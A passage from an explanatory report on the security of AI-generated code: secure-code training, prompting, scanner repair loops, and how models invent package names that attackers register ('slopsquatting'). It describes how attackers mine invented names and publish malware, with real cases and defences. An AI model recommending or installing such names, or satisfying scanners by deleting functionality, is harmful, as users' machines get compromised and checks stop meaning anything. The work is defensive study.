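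More recent methods try to prevent this. The most convincing is SecCoderX, from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026). It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many programs and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely. A second model checks each program for one particular flaw and rewards it if the flaw is absent. To stop the coding model from earning that reward with empty code or code with the functionality removed, the system also compares the program's length and structure with what the model wrote before training.

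Wu and colleagues scored each method by multiplying how well a program works (from 0 to 1) by whether it is secure (0 or 1), and averaging across two benchmarks. These are the scores out of 100, with ProSec, another recent training method, for comparison:

| Model | Before security training | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
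| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX is the only one that improved on the original models. Wu and colleagues report a relative gain of about 10%, which is two to three and a half points in absolute terms. On one of the two benchmarks, an AI judge rather than tests decided whether the code worked. *PurpCode* (2025), which also uses reinforcement learning, reports better security than SafeCoder on every benchmark used, with a 3% gain on one general coding test and a 3% loss on another.

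All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 66 techniques for improving code, not all of them for security, on a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B. Only one technique clearly beat the baseline of generating several answers and keeping the top-ranked one, which is about as many as chance would produce. The security techniques reduced scanner alerts far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

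Kadam also found that, among 13 current models, those with greater general capability tended to write more secure code. But the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten of the deliberately hard SusVibes tasks.

### Asking for secure code

Programmers can ask a model for secure code even if, like most, they can't retrain it. Andročec tested whether asking helps, using 100 descriptions of web applications. Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each built every application twice, once from the plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included parameterised queries, strongly hashed passwords, secure cookies and protection against cross-site request forgery.

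The paragraph cut the average number of findings per application by about a third, from 20 to 13.5, and worked about equally well with both agents. A finding is an alert from one of several scanners, some of which read the code while others probed the running site. Andročec merged duplicates and set aside 832 likely false alarms, which left 6,721 findings. He did not confirm that any of them was exploitable. Most of the improvement came from fewer problems with basic settings, such as missing security headers and badly configured cookies. Serious findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

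The extra paragraph also doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, from about three to six. Serious warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents often treated the security requirements as features to build. Among JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no user accounts, 95% included a login or session package when the prompt had the paragraph, compared with 45% without it.

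Three packages accounted for all the serious warnings from newly added packages. In the group with the security paragraph, 12 JavaScript applications used only alternatives to these three, and none had a serious package warning. The other 67 that needed packages for the same jobs averaged five such warnings each. Naming specific packages in the prompt may therefore help, but Andročec did not test this directly, and 12 applications is a small sample.

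Prompts probably help most when an agent is building something new and still has to choose all the basic settings. In an existing project, the code already there can partly override the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with a general security reminder succeeded every time when similar code in the project was safe, but only 68% of the time when it was not.

### Scanning the code and sending it back

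Another option is to scan the finished code, give the alerts to the model and have it repair the problems. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this with four Claude models on 26 Python tasks, running each set-up ten times. In one set-up, a second AI model reviewed the code, and the system added background on each flaw and how to fix it. This reduced scanner findings by 42% on average. In the other, the coding model also received the alerts from CodeQL and Bandit, a scanner for Python, and findings fell by 57%.

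The strongest model, Opus 4.8, improved less, going from 0.82 findings per program to 0.58, while Haiku 4.5 went from 2.03 to 0.62. Between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced at least one new type of finding. The 57% reduction is not directly comparable with the one-third reduction from Andročec's prompt because the tasks and scanners were different.

The same scanners supplied the alerts and judged the repairs, so a repair could count as successful just by removing the alerts. Surikov checked that the repaired code was valid Python, but not whether it still worked. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that revising code to satisfy a scanner can break it. One of the methods they re-tested, PromSec, repeatedly revises the code and the prompt until a scanner raises no more alerts. With GPT-3.5, it cut the share of working programs from 51% to 32%, and the share that both worked and raised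 no alerts from 32% to 24%. A repair loop should therefore rerun the program's tests after every change.

Scanners can miss many vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues examined a sample of about 40 programs by hand and found vulnerabilities in 21. CodeQL caught two of them, Bandit three and a third scanner, Bearer, nine. AI reviewers often flagged safe programs as well as vulnerable ones. Qwen2.5-72B caught 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe ones, and Llama 3.3-70B flagged every program in the sample.

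## Why do models invent packages, and can attackers exploit it?

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. Programmers download them from a public store called a package registry. The main registry for Python is PyPI and the main one for JavaScript is npm, and one command is enough to install a package:

```
pip install requests
```

This fetches whatever PyPI holds under the name `requests`. A package can run its own code during installation, or later when a program loads it. Anyone with an email address can publish a package. Neither registry reviews first-time uploads, and an unused name generally goes to whoever claims it first.

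A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. Usually the install fails and the user loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask the same model many ordinary coding questions, note which package names it invents, and publish malware under one of them. When the model later gives that name to someone else, the install command works and the attacker's code runs. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model, and someone who is vibe coding may never see the name.

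In typosquatting, an older attack, the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype it. Careful typing protects against this, and defenders can search for names a letter or two away from a famous one. Neither helps much when the user copies a model's recommendation exactly and the name doesn't resemble any real package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for attacks that exploit invented package names, according to Gooding (2025), and the developer Andrew Nesbitt popularised it.

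### Lanyado's demonstrations

The security researcher Bar Lanyado demonstrated the attack before it had that name. In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023), he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, common programming questions. It recommended at least one package that nobody had published for more than 80 of 227 questions about Python and more than 40 of 201 about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. After each answer he asked for more packages, which probably raised these numbers.

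Lanyado then published an npm package under one of the invented names, asked a similar question and got the same name back. When he installed the package, it sent his computer's name and a folder path to his server. He acted as both attacker and victim, so the test showed that each step worked but not that real users would install the package.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`, which people install with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Models often gave the command as `pip install huggingface-cli`, but no package had that name. For his next experiment, Lanyado registered the name in December 2023 and left the package empty. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. By February 2024, the installation instructions for an Alibaba research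 project also included the wrong command, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

A download count records how often computers fetched a file, not how many people installed it. Security scanners and mirrors (copies of the registry) download new packages automatically, and a company's build server may fetch the same package every time it runs. Lanyado published a second package under a nonsense name to estimate the traffic from scanners, but this does not show whether the other downloads came from many users or from one build server fetching the package repeatedly.

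The count also doesn't show why anyone installed the package. The real tool has the same name, so people could easily have guessed the wrong command without a model's help, and others may have copied Alibaba's instructions. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads, and notes that their cause is unclear. An attacker who held the name could probably have reached many computers, but we don't know how many of them would have been reached because of a model's suggestion.

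### How often models invented packages in 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented packages. In it, 16 models wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Llama 2 wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

You can't always tell from code which packages it needs. A Python program that uses the image library OpenCV contains the line `import cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output, showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required, and separately asked which packages would help with the original question. They then checked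 every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. This check would miss an invented name that someone had already registered, so the true rate of invented names could be higher.

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions were of packages that did not exist:

```
440,445 / 2,230,000 = 19.7%
```

The 19.7% is a share of package mentions, most of which came from the follow-up questions rather than the code. People often misread it as the share of code samples containing an invented package. The two rates can differ widely. If an answer names four packages and one is invented, the rate is 25% of mentions but 100% of answers. Spracklen and colleagues did not report the share of code samples, and we can't work it out from the 19.7%.

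The total also depends on the choice of models. Thirteen of the 16 were open models, which averaged 21.7%, while the three commercial ones, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%. Lanyado's 2024 study reported much higher rates, including 24.2% for GPT-4, compared with 4.05% for GPT-4's Python code in this study. The rates aren't directly comparable, because his were shares of answers and he also tested three other programming languages.

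Attackers need names that models will repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times, using four of the models. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur by rerunning prompts. Most names would work against users of only one model, though, since 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output.

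### Where the names come from

Package names follow conventions, so a model that has learned them can produce a plausible name. Next-token prediction doesn't check whether the package exists. The invented name is often the one the model rates most probable. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted models to their most probable tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly, whereas it should have fallen if they were mostly random slips.

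Models invent packages more often when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is very high. For the OpenAI models, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the rate of invented packages only slightly, but at the maximum of 2 the rate reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at that setting they produced more invented packages than real ones.

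About 9% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages. Small misspellings explain few of the others, since only 13% of the invented names were within two letters of a real package and almost half were at least six letters away. Deleted packages, which a model might remember after they have left the registry, made up only 0.17% of the invented names, though the team had expected them to be an important source. Prompts about recent topics produced more invented packages than prompts about older ones.

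When asked directly, three of the four models could distinguish real packages from ones they had invented with more than 75% accuracy. A model may be able to identify a mistake that it still makes, as with vulnerable code.

### Churilov's 2026 replication

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Early versions of the paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. People still quote those figures, but version 4, from November 2026, replaces them because the earlier versions used outdated package lists and counted some correct import statements as invented packages, as with `cv2`. For version 4, Churilov checked the names against the live registries on two days, using two methods for each registry.

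| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst on one measure and best on the other because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained an invented package.

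Churilov concludes that these models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier. The second conclusion rests on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test. The comparison with 2024 is also inexact. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The best 2024 result that Churilov uses, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, covers only Python. The rate is about 3.8% when JavaScript is included.

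All five models invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 42% of the invented mentions, so an attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models. Just over half of the 104 were one letter away from a real package's name, which makes them look more like ordinary typos than the 2024 names did.

The test did not include coding agents. An agent can search the registry before it installs anything, or look for the right name after an install fails, so its rate could be much lower. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the install succeeds and the agent gets no error. Newer models have since replaced the ones Churilov tested. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the tested models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

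### Do attackers register these names?

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had become real packages about six months after the test. At least one had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so registration alone isn't evidence of an attack.

The list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, but only one of the names on it was among the 25. Publication had no detectable effect, although the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. An attacker wouldn't need the list anyway, since Churilov estimates that a similar search would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

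The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had hosted malware and that the registries had already removed.

In the best-documented real case, an invented package name spread through instructions for coding agents. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name to 47 AI-generated "skills" that someone added to a public GitHub repository in October 2025. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of job. Two of these files used the command `npx react-codeshift`, which would download and run an npm package called react-codeshift, but no such package existed. The model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

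Other people copied the files, mostly by copying the whole repository. By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it. Many retellings wrongly suggest that the name spread after he registered it. His empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for mirrors and scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, but downloads by people running the command by hand would look the same in the data. Nobody was harmed, but the case shows that a model only has to invent a name once to create a risk if the name ends up in a file that agents follow.

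Reports of malicious campaigns need more careful reading. In August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of npm packages that installed malware on Windows, Mac and Linux. The Hacker News (2026) counted nearly 800, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846. The original report, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, calls this slopsquatting in its headline but says in the text that the names may be "randomly generated".

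To call this slopsquatting, we would need evidence that models had suggested the names before the attacker registered them. Neither Sonatype nor The Hacker News gives an example of such a name. Sonatype found that many of the names combined recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with other words, and a simple script could generate names like these. The Hacker News reports a suspected link to an earlier dependency-confusion campaign. In that kind of attack, the attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's private package, so that the company's computers fetch the attacker's version.

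The same doubt applies to PhantomRaven, a campaign that published 126 malicious npm packages in 2025 and then at least 88 more. Fixed Intel's *New PhantomRaven NPM attack wave steals dev data via 88 packages* (2026) describes the package names as slopsquatting that mimicked established projects, but such names can also fool people who never asked a model. HalluSquatting, from July 2026, extends slopsquatting beyond packages to other things whose names models invent.

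### Checking names and retraining models

Looking up each name in the registry before installing it catches an invented package only while the name is unclaimed. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup finds the attacker's package and the check passes.

In a small test in *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a classifier that looks for suspicious details, such as few maintainers or no link to a package's source code. Half of the 179 names their system flagged already existed on PyPI, so checking only whether the names existed would not have caught them. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats and low-quality lookalikes, but the classifier also flagged real projects, including one of Mozilla's, so the number of dangerous packages was probably smaller.

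Other defences try to stop the model from inventing the name at all. Spracklen and colleagues tested three on two small open models. In retrieval, the system searched a database of popular packages and added the five closest matches to the prompt. In self-checking, the model judged whether its own suggestions were real and tried again if not. For fine-tuning, the team trained the models further on their earlier answers with the invented packages removed. These are the shares of package mentions that were still invented:

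| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most, but it also made the models worse at writing working code. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Some of the methods for training models to write secure code similarly brought large security gains but fewer working programs. Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama because it classified most package names as real.

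### Restricting the model to listed names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can write after `pip install`. Suppose the list of permitted packages contains only `redis` and `requests`, and the model has written `re`. PackMonitor gives zero probability to every token that would lead to neither name, so the model can continue with `d` or `q`. It can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. The real list held 706,618 packages from PyPI.

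The rate of invented packages fell to zero for all five small models tested, and their HumanEval scores did not change, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. The rate had to be zero because the same list restricts the output and defines which packages count as real. If an attacker's package is on the list, the model can still recommend it. A model steered away from an invented name may also recommend a real package that does the wrong job. Liu and colleagues tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not coding agents or the files in which projects list their packages.

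A curated list also blocks the attacker's package, as long as its maintainers vet each entry. A company could let its programmers and agents install only approved packages, and PackMonitor can work from such a list instead of the full registry. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists a blunt approach that needs constant updating. That objection is fair for a hobbyist who wants to try something new, but less fair for a company whose agents install software unattended.

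### What the registries block

Registries already stop attackers from claiming some invented names. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, called a scope, and outsiders can't publish under it. In one of Churilov's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, but only the OpenTelemetry project can publish under that scope. npm also replaces some malicious packages with placeholders that keep the name occupied. PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. Microsoft's .NET registry reserves prefixes for some large companies, and Lanyado found that this made many of the invented .NET names useless to attackers.

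These rules leave gaps. Churilov sent the earlier list of shared names to PyPI and to Socket, a security company, in April 2026. PyPI replied that 41 of the Python names were still open to registration, and Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were. Blocking the open names among the 104 on the corrected list would be an easy improvement, given how often models repeat them. This would not cover the other 2,178 names from the same test, and newer models may invent different ones.
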